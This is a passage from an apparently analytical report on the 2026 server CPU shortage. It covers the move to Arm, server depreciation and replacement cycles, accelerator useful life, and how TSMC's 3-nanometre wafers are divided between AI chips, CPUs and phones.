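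- The program may run correctly but slowly. Nvidia's Grace, the predecessor of Vera, slows down when a large program jumps between widely scattered pieces of code, and Nvidia's tuning guide describes speedups of 50% from placing related code closer together.

Software written in Java, Python or JavaScript usually moves to Arm easily because the common runtimes that execute it already support Arm. Web servers and popular open-source databases also have Arm versions. Arm also suits host CPUs, since one company often controls all the software on them. Amazon already uses its Arm-based Graviton chips to host its Trainium3 accelerators. Google is moving Gmail and YouTube to Axion, its own Arm chip, while keeping some of their servers on x86.

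Large users recover the cost far sooner than small ones, because much of the work is the same for any size of fleet. For example, if converting programs costs $500,000 in engineers' time and cuts the server bill by 20%, a company that spends $10 million a year on servers saves $2 million a year and recovers the cost in three months. A company that spends $200,000 a year saves $40,000 and needs more than 12 years. This helps explain why Amazon discounted its second-generation Graviton heavily to persuade customers to convert their programs, and why ordinary businesses have moved slowly. Coding agents can probably do much of the routine work, which would lower the cost for small companies, but testing and vendors' approval would still take time.

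The tools that agents use most in their sandboxes, such as compilers, Python and version-control software, all run on Arm, but existing training tasks are harder to move. The frozen repository in a coding task needs the exact libraries that the project used at the time, and old libraries often have no ready-made Arm version. A lab would have to rebuild each task's disk image for Arm and check that the known correct solution still passes the tests. If 5% of 20,000 tasks failed that check, engineers would have to repair or drop 1,000 of them. Labs can avoid the problem in new tasks by supporting Arm from the start.

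### The demand moves to TSMC

Arm chips reduce demand on Intel's factories, but TSMC makes every one in the table above on its 3-nanometre lines, where it also makes accelerators. One of Vera's six dies is made on these lines, and it is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. With the same round figures for dies per wafer and yield as in the earlier accelerator example, a million Veras take about 25,000 wafers, the same number as half a million accelerators with two large dies each. Veras also use some of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, because their six dies sit in a CoWoS package.

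Arm's chip uses two dies, each about half that size, so it needs roughly as much silicon as Vera. At $10,000 a chip, which is a guess, the $20 billion of demand that Arm reported would come to two million CPUs. Making them would take about 50,000 wafers, the same number as a million accelerators would take. Smaller dies have better yields, so the CPUs would need somewhat fewer wafers than that. But in a year when 3-nanometre wafers are scarce, TSMC could meet this demand in full only by giving other customers less.

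Hyperscalers face the same trade-off between their own products. If TSMC gives Amazon a fixed number of 3-nanometre wafers, each one that Amazon uses for Graviton5 is one fewer for its Trainium accelerators. Intel also increased demand at outside foundries by sending them more of its PC chips to make room for Xeons in its own fabs, although falling PC sales should now reduce those orders.

Other companies could ease the load on TSMC by having Intel make their CPUs, but few do so yet. Outside customers provided $293 million of revenue to Intel's foundry division in the second quarter of 2026, about 5% of the division's total. The 14A process that Intel is promoting to these customers will not reach high volume until 2028.

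## How do server replacement and depreciation cycles affect the shortage?

Some server CPU orders in 2026 came from owners who wanted to replace old machines. Unlike an AI lab that has run out of sandboxes, these owners can usually wait, because their old servers still work. Their timing can therefore move millions of orders from one year to another.

Those decisions depend on how long a server lasts, which can mean its accounting life, its physical life or its economic life. The accounting life, called the "useful life" in annual reports, is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price. A $30,000 server costs $6,000 a year in depreciation over five years and $5,000 a year over six. The physical life ends when the hardware fails permanently or the manufacturer stops supplying parts and security fixes, often after about a decade. The economic life ends when the server's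 work is worth less than its power and upkeep, or when a newer machine in the same space would earn enough extra to cover its own cost.

A company can keep running a server after it is fully depreciated, paying only for power and upkeep. But companies are supposed to choose an accounting life that matches how long they plan to use their servers, so changes to accounting lives in the largest buyers' annual reports are a good public record of when those buyers expect to replace their servers.

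### How cloud companies changed the life of a server

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta all lengthened the useful lives of their servers between 2022 and 2025. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon's filings for the 2022 and 2024 figures, and Hudson Labs also tracks Microsoft's policy. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* gives the date of its change, and Bryce Elder's *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* in the Financial Times gives the effect on profit. Meta announced its change with its 2024 results.

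| From | Company | Server life | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Amazon | 4 to 5 years | $3.6 billion less depreciation |
| July 2022 | Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | Higher reported margins |
| January 2023 | Alphabet | Raised to 6 years | About $3 billion more profit |
| January 2024 | Amazon | 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion less depreciation |
| January 2025 | Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | $2.9 billion less depreciation |
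| January 2025 | Amazon | 6 to 5 years, for some equipment | $1.4 billion more depreciation |

The effects are large because a change in useful life applies to servers already in use. After three years, a $30,000 server on a five-year life has $12,000 left to depreciate. The company can charge $6,000 in each of the next two years or, if it moves to a six-year life, $4,000 in each of the next three. The annual charge falls by a third, although the company has spent the same amount. Amazon's 2024 change added $2.5 billion to net income, about 4% of that year's total.

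In 2022 Amazon attributed the longer lives to continuous improvements in its hardware, software and data centre designs. Three years later it was the only one of the four to shorten them. In its annual report for 2025, Amazon (2026) attributes this to faster technology development, particularly in AI. It also retired some equipment early, which added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. Amazon expected those retirements to reduce its 2025 operating income by another $0.6 billion, the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet reports.

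Meta went the other way in the same month, but the two companies ended up only half a year apart. Alphabet still generally uses six years. Microsoft gives a range of two to six years but does not say which equipment may have shorter lives. Its latest change extends the depreciation period for data centre and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, starting in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

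### A fleet of 60 million servers

Suppose the world's companies own 60 million servers, bought evenly over the past five years, and replace each one after five years. They then need 12 million new servers a year. These round numbers are realistic in scale, since the 100 million Xeons that Intel shipped in the five years to November 2022 were enough for 10 million two-processor servers a year.

In 2023, in this example, every owner decides to keep servers for six years. In 2026 they all return to five.

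| Year | Server life | Purchases that fall due | New servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 years | 2017 | 12 million |
| 2023 | 6 years | none | 0 |
| 2024 | 6 years | 2018 | 12 million |
| 2025 | 6 years | 2019 | 12 million |
| 2026 | 5 years | 2020 and 2021 | 24 million |
| 2027 | 5 years | 2022 | 12 million |
| 2028 | 5 years | 2023 (nobody bought any) | 0 |

Servers bought in 2018 would have been due for replacement in 2023, but the extra year of use delays that to 2024, so none are due in 2023. In 2026, owners return to replacing servers after five years, so they need 24 million to replace those from both 2020 and 2021. From 2023 to 2026 they buy 48 million servers, as many as they would have bought without any changes. If they had kept replacing servers after six years, they would have needed an average of 10 million a year.

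The gap in purchases also repeats, because servers that were never bought don't need replacing. On a five-year replacement cycle, the year without purchases in 2023 leads to another in 2028, and the doubled purchases of 2026 recur in 2031.

Owners don't all change their replacement cycles at once, so the actual wave is much flatter. If they took three years to return to a five-year cycle, replacements would peak at 16 million a year instead of 24 million. Only Amazon has shortened its accounting lives, and only for some of its equipment.

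### Servers from the pandemic

The real fleet includes an unusually large number of servers that cloud companies bought when work, shopping and meetings moved online. Wong and Patel say data-centre CPUs grew faster during that boom than ever before. With a six-year life, servers from 2020, 2021 and 2022 are due for replacement in 2026, 2027 and 2028. With Amazon's five-year life, they are due a year earlier. In 2025, Amazon's five-year machines from 2020 therefore came due at the same time as its six-year machines from 2019.

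Most of these extra servers will therefore be due for replacement during the shortage, which Intel expects to last into 2028. If owners had bought 15 million servers a year during the pandemic instead of 12 million, replacement orders would be 25% higher than normal in each year those servers were replaced, assuming server lifespans stayed the same.

Longer server lives may also have contributed to the shortage by reducing orders between 2022 and 2024, while cloud companies were moving their budgets to GPUs. Wong and Patel describe server CPU revenue in that period as roughly stagnant. Intel therefore had little reason to expand before demand jumped in late 2025. We don't know how much of the weakness came from longer server lives, because GPU spending would have reduced CPU budgets anyway.

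### One new CPU for seven old ones

Owners can replace old servers with fewer new ones. AMD advertises that one of its dense Turin processors can do the work of seven older ones, and Wong and Patel say a ratio of 10 to 1 or more is achievable. They report that owners are retiring millions of pandemic-era servers with Intel's Cascade Lake chips, and that the new machines do the same work with less than a fifth of the power.

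At those ratios, the replacement wave takes far fewer new CPUs than replacing a normal year's servers one for one. The 24 million servers due for replacement in the example's peak year contain 48 million CPUs, at two each. Replacing them takes about 6.9 million new CPUs at 7 to 1, or 4.8 million at 10 to 1. Even if the ordinary workload had grown 10% a year for five years, the 7-to-1 case would need only about 11 million. Replacing a normal year's 12 million servers one for one would take 24 million.

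Consolidation reduces the number of chips needed much more than the amount of silicon. Mainstream Xeons of the Cascade Lake period had at most 28 cores, so seven of the largest have about as many cores as one 192-core Turin. Consolidation also moves orders to the largest new chips, which are made on the most crowded lines. Dense Turin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Granite Rapids uses Intel 3. Many ordinary organisations will not consolidate this far; a hospital with four servers, for example, is unlikely to put everything on one.

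The new servers may also use more than a fifth of the power of the old ones. If the old chips drew about 200 watts each, seven of them drew 1,400 watts, and AMD rates a Turin at 500 watts, a little over a third as much. To reach a fifth, each Turin would have to replace more than seven old chips, or the new servers would have to save power by using fewer memory modules, fans and power supplies. Replacing one million old servers that draw 400 watts each, or 400 megawatts in total, would therefore free between 260 and 320 megawatts, enough for 130,000 to 160,000 accelerators at two kilowatts each.

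Electricity savings alone rarely justify buying a new server. Replacing seven old servers with one new one saves roughly two kilowatts, which costs about $1,400 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the new server may cost $60,000. The freed power is worth far more to a company that wants to install accelerators and cannot get a larger grid connection. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the cost of data-centre capacity at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt in an October 2026 podcast, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). If that figure covers the building and its power equipment but no chips, two kilowatts of new capacity would cost $30,000, half the price of the server. Feeley seems to count the chips too, which would make the saving smaller.

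The power freed by replacing old servers helps only if the owner has accelerators to use it, and in 2026 many companies found wafers harder to get than power. Older data halls may also lack the cooling that dense racks of accelerators need.

### How much of the 2026 demand is replacement?

Nobody seems to have published a split between replacement and other demand for server CPUs. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected ageing cloud and company servers to enter a replacement cycle lasting several years while AI raised demand for CPUs. They used this to forecast memory demand and didn't give a share for replacement.

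Server makers' sales figures don't separate the two either. Dell reported $15.0 billion of revenue from traditional servers and networking in the quarter to 30 October 2026, up 235% from a year earlier. Most of that increase could come from higher prices. With revenue 3.35 times as high, Dell would have sold only about 12% more servers if the average price had tripled, as prices did for some memory-heavy machines, and about two thirds more if it had doubled. "Traditional" servers can also be used for AI work, because a lab that rents sandboxes uses the same machines as a bank.

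If the "millions" of Cascade Lake servers that Wong and Patel expect to be retired means three million in a year, owners would retire six million CPUs. If each new CPU replaced seven old ones, owners would need about 860,000 new CPUs, some 4% of the roughly 20 million Xeons that Intel shipped each year before ChatGPT. If they replaced the old CPUs one for one, they would need six million, or 30%. Other old servers would add to both figures. Replacement could therefore be a minor part of 2026 demand or close to a third of it, depending mostly on how far owners consolidate.

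Replacement of servers bought during the pandemic is unlikely to be the main reason the shortage came as such a surprise. Intel and AMD know when they sold their chips, so they could anticipate those replacements years in advance. AMD also attributed the jump in its market forecasts to inference and agents.

### Do accelerators last three years or more than five?

The economic life of accelerators is much more disputed. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks AI chips last three years or less, according to Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from early 2026. If so, companies that spread the cost over five or six years overstate their profits. Burry calls understating depreciation in this way "one of the most common frauds of the modern era", according to Elder. Fortune (2026) describes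 a similar argument by the investment strategist Chris Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and railway tracks, which their owners depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

The argument for a short useful life is that new chips improve quickly. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by 50 to 100%. If a new chip does three times the work for 1.5 times the price, each unit of work costs half as much, and customers should pay half as much for the old chip. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, would rent for $2.00 an hour in 2024 and $1.00 in 2026. The rent would fall to about $0.70 once the next generation, Rubin, ships in volume in 2027.

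Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, doesn't think older chips lose value quickly when chips are scarce. He says AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts, at up to $2.40 an hour, for H100s that were already about two years old.

Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour if it lasts five years. That covers the chip, its server, networking, the data centre and staff, and comes to about $61,000 over 43,800 hours. He gives the gross margin as roughly 35% at a rent of $1.90 an hour, and a little more at $2.00. Those percentages fit profit divided by cost, usually called the markup, rather than profit divided by revenue, which is the usual meaning of margin.

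| Rent per hour | Profit per hour | Margin (profit ÷ rent) | Markup (profit ÷ cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $0.50 | 26% | 36% |
| $2.00 | $0.60 | 30% | 43% |
| $2.40 | $1.00 | 42% | 71% |

These margins are based on the same rent for all five years. If the rent is $2.00 for the first two years, $1.00 in the third and $0.70 in the last two, the average is $1.28 and the owner loses about $5,300 per chip. If the rent is $2.00 for the first two years and $2.40 for the last three, the average is $2.24 and the owner makes about $37,000 per chip.

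The owner in the losing case would still keep the chip running. Suppose $1.00 of the $1.40 hourly cost pays for equipment and $0.40 pays for power, staff and other running costs (this split is a guess). At a rent of $0.70, the chip earns $0.30 an hour more than it costs to run, so switching it off after three years would make the loss worse.

The accounts would still be wrong. The equipment cost $43,800, and five-year depreciation leaves it valued at $17,520 after three years. In the losing case, the remaining two years bring in only about $5,300 after running costs, so the accounts overstate the chip's value by more than $12,000. This is the overstatement Burry complains about. At a rent of $2.40, the last two years bring in about $35,000, twice the value in the accounts. Burry's argument therefore holds whenever rents fall quickly, even though the chip's working life is much longer than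 three years.

Rents fall quickly only if buyers can get as many new chips as they want. Patel agrees that with unlimited supplies of Rubin, the price of an H100 would fall as the critics expect. When new chips are short, a customer can't choose the cheaper one, so the rent depends on the value of what the old chip can produce, which better models raise. By his account, an H100 generates more text with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than it did with GPT-4 in 2023 because the newer model uses fewer active parameters, and the text is worth more.

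The 2026 evidence favours Patel. Chiam and colleagues found that on-demand rents for GPUs of the H100's generation were still rising, although those chips were then almost two generations old. They work at Patel's firm, so their report is not independent of his. According to Feeley, Zuckerberg said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after fully depreciating them. Meta also gains from long lives, since lengthening the depreciation period to 5.5 years added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income, by Hudson Labs' figures. But H100s that entered service in 2023 are now more than three years old and still in demand, which is hard to reconcile with a life of three years or less.

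That result may not hold for chips installed in 2026, which will be three years old in 2029. If factories have caught up with demand by then, rents for those chips could follow the falling path. Owners have also gained less from the recent increase in rents than the $2.40 contracts suggest. Patel says that more than 98% of the capacity at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, is on contracts longer than three years. Customers who signed before the increase pay the old price until their contracts end.

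Power shortages, by contrast, encourage owners to replace accelerators sooner. At a site with no spare electricity, an H100 uses power that could run a newer chip doing several times the work. If the owner can get the newer chip, replacing the H100 is profitable even while its rent still covers its running costs. Accelerators therefore stay in service longest when chips are harder to get than power, as was usual in 2026.

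### Does scarcity keep old CPU servers running too?

Much of the same reasoning applies to CPUs. An owner who faces a long wait for a new Xeon is better off keeping the old server than having none. High memory prices are another reason to keep it. One server that replaces seven old ones needs a lot of memory, and if its price has tripled from $60,000 to $180,000, neither the electricity saving nor the freed capacity comes close to paying for it. The newest Xeon and EPYC servers also need a later type of memory than Cascade Lake servers use, so an owner who replaces an old machine may have to buy all of its memory again.

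Old servers may also suit some of the new work. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes hardly used the CPU, and memory often ran out first, so a slow server with plenty of memory can hold many idle sandboxes. Old servers are less suited to heavy compiles and test suites, especially in training runs where a late result holds up accelerators.

Old CPU servers are a less valuable use of scarce power than old accelerators. When a cloud company has accelerators waiting for electricity, a rack of Cascade Lake machines is the obvious thing to remove. Wong and Patel described such retirements in February, when Intel had already run out of stock. Memory became much more expensive later in the year, and the incentive to keep old machines has grown since then. There is little direct evidence that owners are now delaying replacement, and none of the four companies has announced a longer server life in 2026.

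If owners do delay replacing servers, they ease the shortage now but prolong it. In the example fleet, suppose manufacturers can supply only 15 million replacement servers a year. Of the 24 million servers due for replacement in 2026, owners would keep 9 million for another year. Another 12 million come due in 2027, bringing the total to 21 million, so 6 million would have to wait again. The backlog clears in 2028 only because the example has no servers from 2023 to replace. Real fleets include servers bought every year, so delayed orders would still be competing with AI companies' orders when Intel's new lines in Ireland and Oregon begin to deliver.

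## How much of TSMC's most advanced output goes to AI, and who gets the rest?

Intel's new lines will not help buyers whose CPUs are made by TSMC. Those buyers compete with accelerator buyers for wafers, mainly on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre generation. N3 accounted for 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other node, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), a Japanese business report. Until 2026, most N3 wafers were used for phone and PC chips.

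### Why accelerators came to N3 after phones

N3 began to earn revenue in 2023, when Apple was its main customer. Qualcomm and MediaTek followed with phone processors and Intel with PC chips. Accelerators arrived later largely because big dies are more likely to contain a defect, and defects are most common when a process is new. If the defects land independently of each other:

share of dies with no defect = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

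On a young process with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of 1-square-centimetre phone chips would be free of defects, but only 2% of 8-square-centimetre accelerator dies would be. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the shares are 95% and 67%. Few designers would launch a large die at the higher defect rate.

Accelerator designers have therefore mostly stayed one node behind the newest (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Apple-TSMC*). Apple paid for much of the early learning on new nodes instead. It has taken more than half of the wafers at the launch of every TSMC node since 20 nanometres, and TSMC knew Apple's orders three years ahead.

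The first version of TSMC's N3 process had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. Adoption widened with N3E, a cheaper version with far fewer EUV layers. By 2026 the process was mature, and Chiam and colleagues list the accelerator families that were moving to it at almost the same time.

| Designer | Earlier accelerators | Accelerators that use N3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell (N5 family) | Rubin |
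| Google | TPU v6 (N5 family) | TPU v7, from 2025, and v8 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 (N5 family) | Trainium3 |
| AMD | MI325X | MI350X; the supporting dies of MI400, whose compute dies use N2 |

The chips around the accelerators are moving to N3 too. Rubin racks use it for the switches that link the GPUs, and the chips that drive their optical cables are starting to use it. All of these chips share production lines with Vera, dense Turin and other server CPUs.

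### Two estimates, 12% and 60%

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own models of accelerator production and foundry capacity. "AI" here means accelerators, their host CPUs and network chips. Phone chips and other CPUs make up most of the rest. The article gives no range for either figure.

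Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of advanced logic wafers but more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed price per wafer. TSMC earned about $8 billion from N3 in the fourth quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 a wafer makes about 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of 385,000. To estimate demand, Epoch AI uses company revenue to work out how many accelerators of each type the designers sold, adds finished and half-finished chips that were unsold, and converts the total into wafers.

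Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) uses the same approach and puts the accelerators' share of advanced logic at about 11% for 2024 and 2025. The notes to the full dataset put it at about 10% for 2025. The 10% and 12% estimates both count roughly 400,000 wafers for accelerators, and differ mostly in the total they divide by. The 12% estimate uses 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, because it starts and ends the year about four months early to allow for manufacturing time. The quarterly figures in the dataset add up to 3.8 million for calendar 2025.

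### Why both can be right

The largest difference between the 12% and 60% figures is which nodes they cover. Epoch AI's total covers all nodes from 3 to 5 nanometres, and N3 was only about 37% of that in 2025. Nearly all accelerators were still made on the N5 family. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers that year than the four designers combined.

The 2026 estimate can be roughly converted to wafers for comparison with Epoch AI's figures. TrendForce, relaying a Taiwanese press report in May, put N3 capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 and 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) gives 180,000 for the end of the year. These figures suggest about 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, and AI's 60% share would be 1.1 million.

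Nvidia's Blackwell adds to this, because it is still made on the N5 family and Chiam and colleagues expected it to outsell Rubin in 2026. If Nvidia uses as many N5-family wafers in 2026 as it used for all its accelerators in 2025, it will need another 280,000. TSMC made about 2.2 million N5-family wafers in 2025. If it makes as many in 2026, AI takes 1.4 million of 4.1 million wafers, or about a third. AI's share of advanced logic has therefore risen a great deal since 2025, but by much less than from 12% to 60%.

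Even this comparison is uneven, because Epoch AI leaves out host CPUs and network chips, which would raise its 2025 figure. It also has no stock figures for Google and Amazon, so it probably undercounts their chips.

AI chips will become harder to distinguish from other chips as agents spread. A Graviton5 that hosts Trainium accelerators is an AI chip by Chiam and colleagues' definition. The same chip running sandboxes for thousands of agents in a CPU-only server would presumably fall into the other 40%. Some of the "non-AI" wafers that AI is displacing are therefore used for chips that AI companies want.

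The 2027 forecast leaves very little N3 output for uses other than AI. 정 reports that capacity will rise to 210,000 wafers a month by the middle of 2027, which would put N3 output at about 2.4 million wafers for the year. The 14% outside AI would be around 340,000 wafers, down from about 760,000 in 2026. Phones alone account for 437,000 of the 2026 wafers.

That forecast may change again. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, expected Nvidia to overtake Apple in N3 wafers by the end of 2027. But if everyone outside AI shares 14% of the 2027 wafers, Nvidia must overtake Apple much sooner. Either the January article gave a very late date for a shift already under way, or the firm's forecast changed sharply in two months.

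### Evidence since March

TSMC's results since then are consistent with a rapid shift towards AI but don't confirm the exact percentages. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, provided 66% of revenue in the second quarter and 68% in the third. The category also covers network chips, server and PC processors, and Apple's Mac chips, as Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* notes, so these figures overstate AI's share.

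N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33% in the third quarter while total revenue grew 16%, so N3 revenue grew about 28% in three months. N2 revenue roughly tripled from a small base. Revenue from the N5 family was about flat.

TSMC's smartphone revenue grew 10%, or roughly $1 billion, in the third quarter. N2 revenue rose by more than $2 billion in the same quarter, and Patel says Apple takes most of N2's output in 2026. Phone makers could therefore have bought fewer N3 wafers even as they spent more. *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) reports that phone-chip designers began moving some flagship processors to N2 in 2026 partly to be sure of getting wafers. They may keep using N2 for some models and older nodes for others through 2027.

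*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. Amazon's chip division had recently obtained more N3 wafers for its AI chips. Apple's continued hold on that capacity suggests that phones were gradually losing their place on N3 as of September.

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors in September that demand for a new node usually weakens after two or three years but that demand for N3 had stayed strong, according to udn's *台積：長期毛利率56%有信心* (2026). He expected AI agents to spread demand from accelerators to CPUs. In October, chief executive C.C. Wei said that demand for AI CPUs and network chips was growing alongside that for accelerators, and announced another N3 factory because orders had exceeded expectations (NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*).

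The shortage of CoWoS packaging has not eased as much as Chiam and colleagues expected. In July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. In October, he said supply still fell short despite large increases every year. N3 wafers and CoWoS may therefore both limit accelerator supply, and HBM may as well.

### Who gets wafers first?

TSMC decides how to divide N3 wafers, and observers disagree about which customers it prefers. Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics. Accelerators bring in more money per chip because they have larger dies and more complex packages, and AI has provided most of TSMC's growth. The Reuters report carried by RTÉ in February went further, stating without a named source that TSMC had put AI chips first and left limited capacity for CPUs.

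Patel described nearly the opposite preference in the same month as his colleagues' article. He said TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for Graviton than for Trainium, and AMD wafers for CPUs than for GPUs. TSMC has lived through booms that ended badly, so it prefers to supply steady, slower-growing products first and then give what is left to the fastest-growing ones.

TSMC could favor CPU makers and still give most of its wafers to AI. Suppose it has 100,000 additional wafers. CPU makers ask for 10,000 and get 9,000, while AI accelerator designers ask for 200,000 and get 91,000. CPU makers get 90% of their request and accelerator designers get less than half of theirs, but AI still takes 91% of the new wafers. Reports of AI's share and accounts of TSMC's preferences can therefore both be accurate.

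The date of an order also matters. Patel says Nvidia won its large share by signing non-cancellable commitments before Google or Amazon did. When Google asked for many more TPU wafers for 2026, TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps add 5 to 10%. Patel calls this a narrative he pieced together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong. But if TSMC rewards early orders, CPU makers were at a disadvantage in 2026, because their customers' demand jumped after most of the year's wafers were sold.

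Patel's argument about steady demand also applies less well to CPUs than it did in March. In about eight months, AMD raised its forecast for annual growth in the server CPU market from 18% to more than 50%, so a cautious factory planner would now see demand for CPUs as much more like demand for accelerators. However, AMD expects to double its server revenue in 2027, which would be impossible if TSMC were severely limiting its wafer supply.

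In July, Wei told an analyst who asked about this that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so as to "balance the CPU, GPU, XPU's ratio" (an XPU is a custom accelerator such as a TPU). This treats the chips as parts of one system, in which a missing CPU can make an accelerator less useful. Wei's answer didn't include the ratio TSMC has in mind or what happens to a customer who wants a different one.

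TSMC also checks customers' forecasts against the progress of AI data centres, including buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips won't sit in storage. Wei joked that every customer tells the truth, but that all their truths together are not the truth. These checks favour customers who can point to a finished building. A company that wants CPUs for ordinary cloud servers has less physical evidence of its demand, which may be just as real.

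Price affects who gets wafers less than it would in an auction. Wei said that TSMC does not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. Epoch AI says AI chip designers can outbid other buyers of logic wafers, but they seem to secure supply by ordering early, paying deposits and making commitments they can't cancel. A smaller CPU designer may therefore be unable to get more wafers by offering a higher price.

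Apple remains a huge TSMC customer, but its position is weakening on the newest lines. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that it will take 48% of wafers across N2 and its variant A16, the first time in a decade that it would not dominate a new node. TSMC designed A16 mainly for large computing chips, and phones will not use it. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple's share to recover to 67% on A14, which TSMC plans to produce in volume from 2028. Patel, by contrast, expects Apple to become an ordinary customer as TSMC's other business outgrows it.

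### How many accelerators could phone wafers make?

Phone makers use the largest remaining pool of N3 wafers that TSMC could redirect to AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that they will use 437,000 wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved 5% of those to AI, it could make about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 25%, or about 109,000 wafers, would yield about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

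That is only about six Rubins per wafer, far fewer than the 20 implied by the earlier accelerator example, which used round figures of 60 large dies per wafer and a 70% die yield. Lower yield could explain part of the gap. Kundojjala and colleagues put N3 yield above 80% for a die of 1.5 square centimetres. At exactly 80%, the defect formula would give about 0.15 defects per square centimetre, and only 30% of dies of 8 square centimetres would be free of defects. A wafer would then produce about nine Rubins.

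Chiam and colleagues may also have included the N3 wafers for each Rubin's share of CPUs and network chips. Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt for complete data centres supports this. At the same six or so Rubins per wafer, a gigawatt would hold about 350,000 Rubins. Each would use 2.8 kilowatts, including its share of everything else at the site, which is plausible for a working data centre.

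Each extra Rubin also needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million need about 200 million gigabytes, or roughly 5% of the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for 2026. Memory makers could in principle produce it by giving up less than 2% of the world's total DRAM output, but they have little reason to, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM by March. HBM was already scarce before the year began. Epoch AI estimates that the four accelerator designers took 97% of the world's supply in the last quarter of 2025.

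The number of phone wafers that TSMC can redirect depends on phone sales. In March, phone makers were ordering for low single-digit growth in units, while Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a low double-digit fall as expensive memory pushed up phone prices. A swing from 3% growth to a 12% decline would free about 64,000 wafers, enough for some 400,000 Rubins, if sales of phones with N3 chips fell as much as sales of other phones. They will probably fall less, because N3 processors go into expensive phones, and Wei said in July that the pressure was on price-sensitive products. TSMC's growing phone revenue in the third quarter also shows no sign of a slump.

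Apple's over-ordering is a smaller source of spare wafers. Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needs and cut the order during the year, and that TSMC could plan for the lower number. But a wafer takes 24 to 30 weeks to become a finished accelerator, so wafers that TSMC redirects after about June will not add to that year's shipments.

### What does a CPU cost in accelerators?

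TSMC can also make more CPUs by making fewer accelerators on the same lines. How many accelerators it gives up per CPU depends on how much N3 silicon the CPU needs. The table assumes 8 square centimetres for Vera's main die, 4 for each of the two dies in Arm's chip and 0.85 for each of the 12 core dies in AMD's dense Turin. The AMD figure is a guess.

The table's die counts allow for 3 millimetres of wasted wafer edge, as Epoch AI's do, except that the count for the largest dies is the earlier round figure of 60. The lower numbers are based on 0.15 defects per square centimetre. The higher ones are based on 0.045, which gives the 70% yield in the earlier example.

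| Chip | N3 dies per chip | Dies that fit on a wafer | Working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 2 large | 60 | 9–20 |
| Nvidia Vera CPU | 1 large | 60 | 17–40 |
| Arm's own CPU | 2 medium | 137 | 36–54 |
| AMD dense Turin CPU | 12 small | 728 | 51–55 |

The low figures for large dies are pessimistic, because Nvidia can sell chips with a few faulty units switched off. Vera's figure could still be lower than the table shows, because Wong and Patel describe only one of its six dies as made on N3, while Chiam and colleagues write that all of its silicon is made on N3.

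Small dies give far more cores per wafer. A wafer of dense Turins has roughly 10,000 cores, while a wafer of Veras has 1,500 to 3,500. A Vera core is faster, but even if it were twice as fast, the Turin wafer would still support more sandboxes. A cloud company that wants CPUs for agents and is short of N3 wafers should therefore prefer chips made of small dies, unless its work depends on the speed of each core.

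If Nvidia has a fixed number of N3 wafers and its customers want one Vera per Rubin instead of one per two, it can make 17% fewer GPUs. A Rubin uses two large dies and a Vera uses one of about the same size, so yield affects both equally, and the new mix needs 3 dies per GPU instead of 2.5. The loss could be as small as 7% if SemiAnalysis's figure of six Rubins per wafer includes a lot of N3 silicon for network chips, because each GPU would then already take up more of a wafer.

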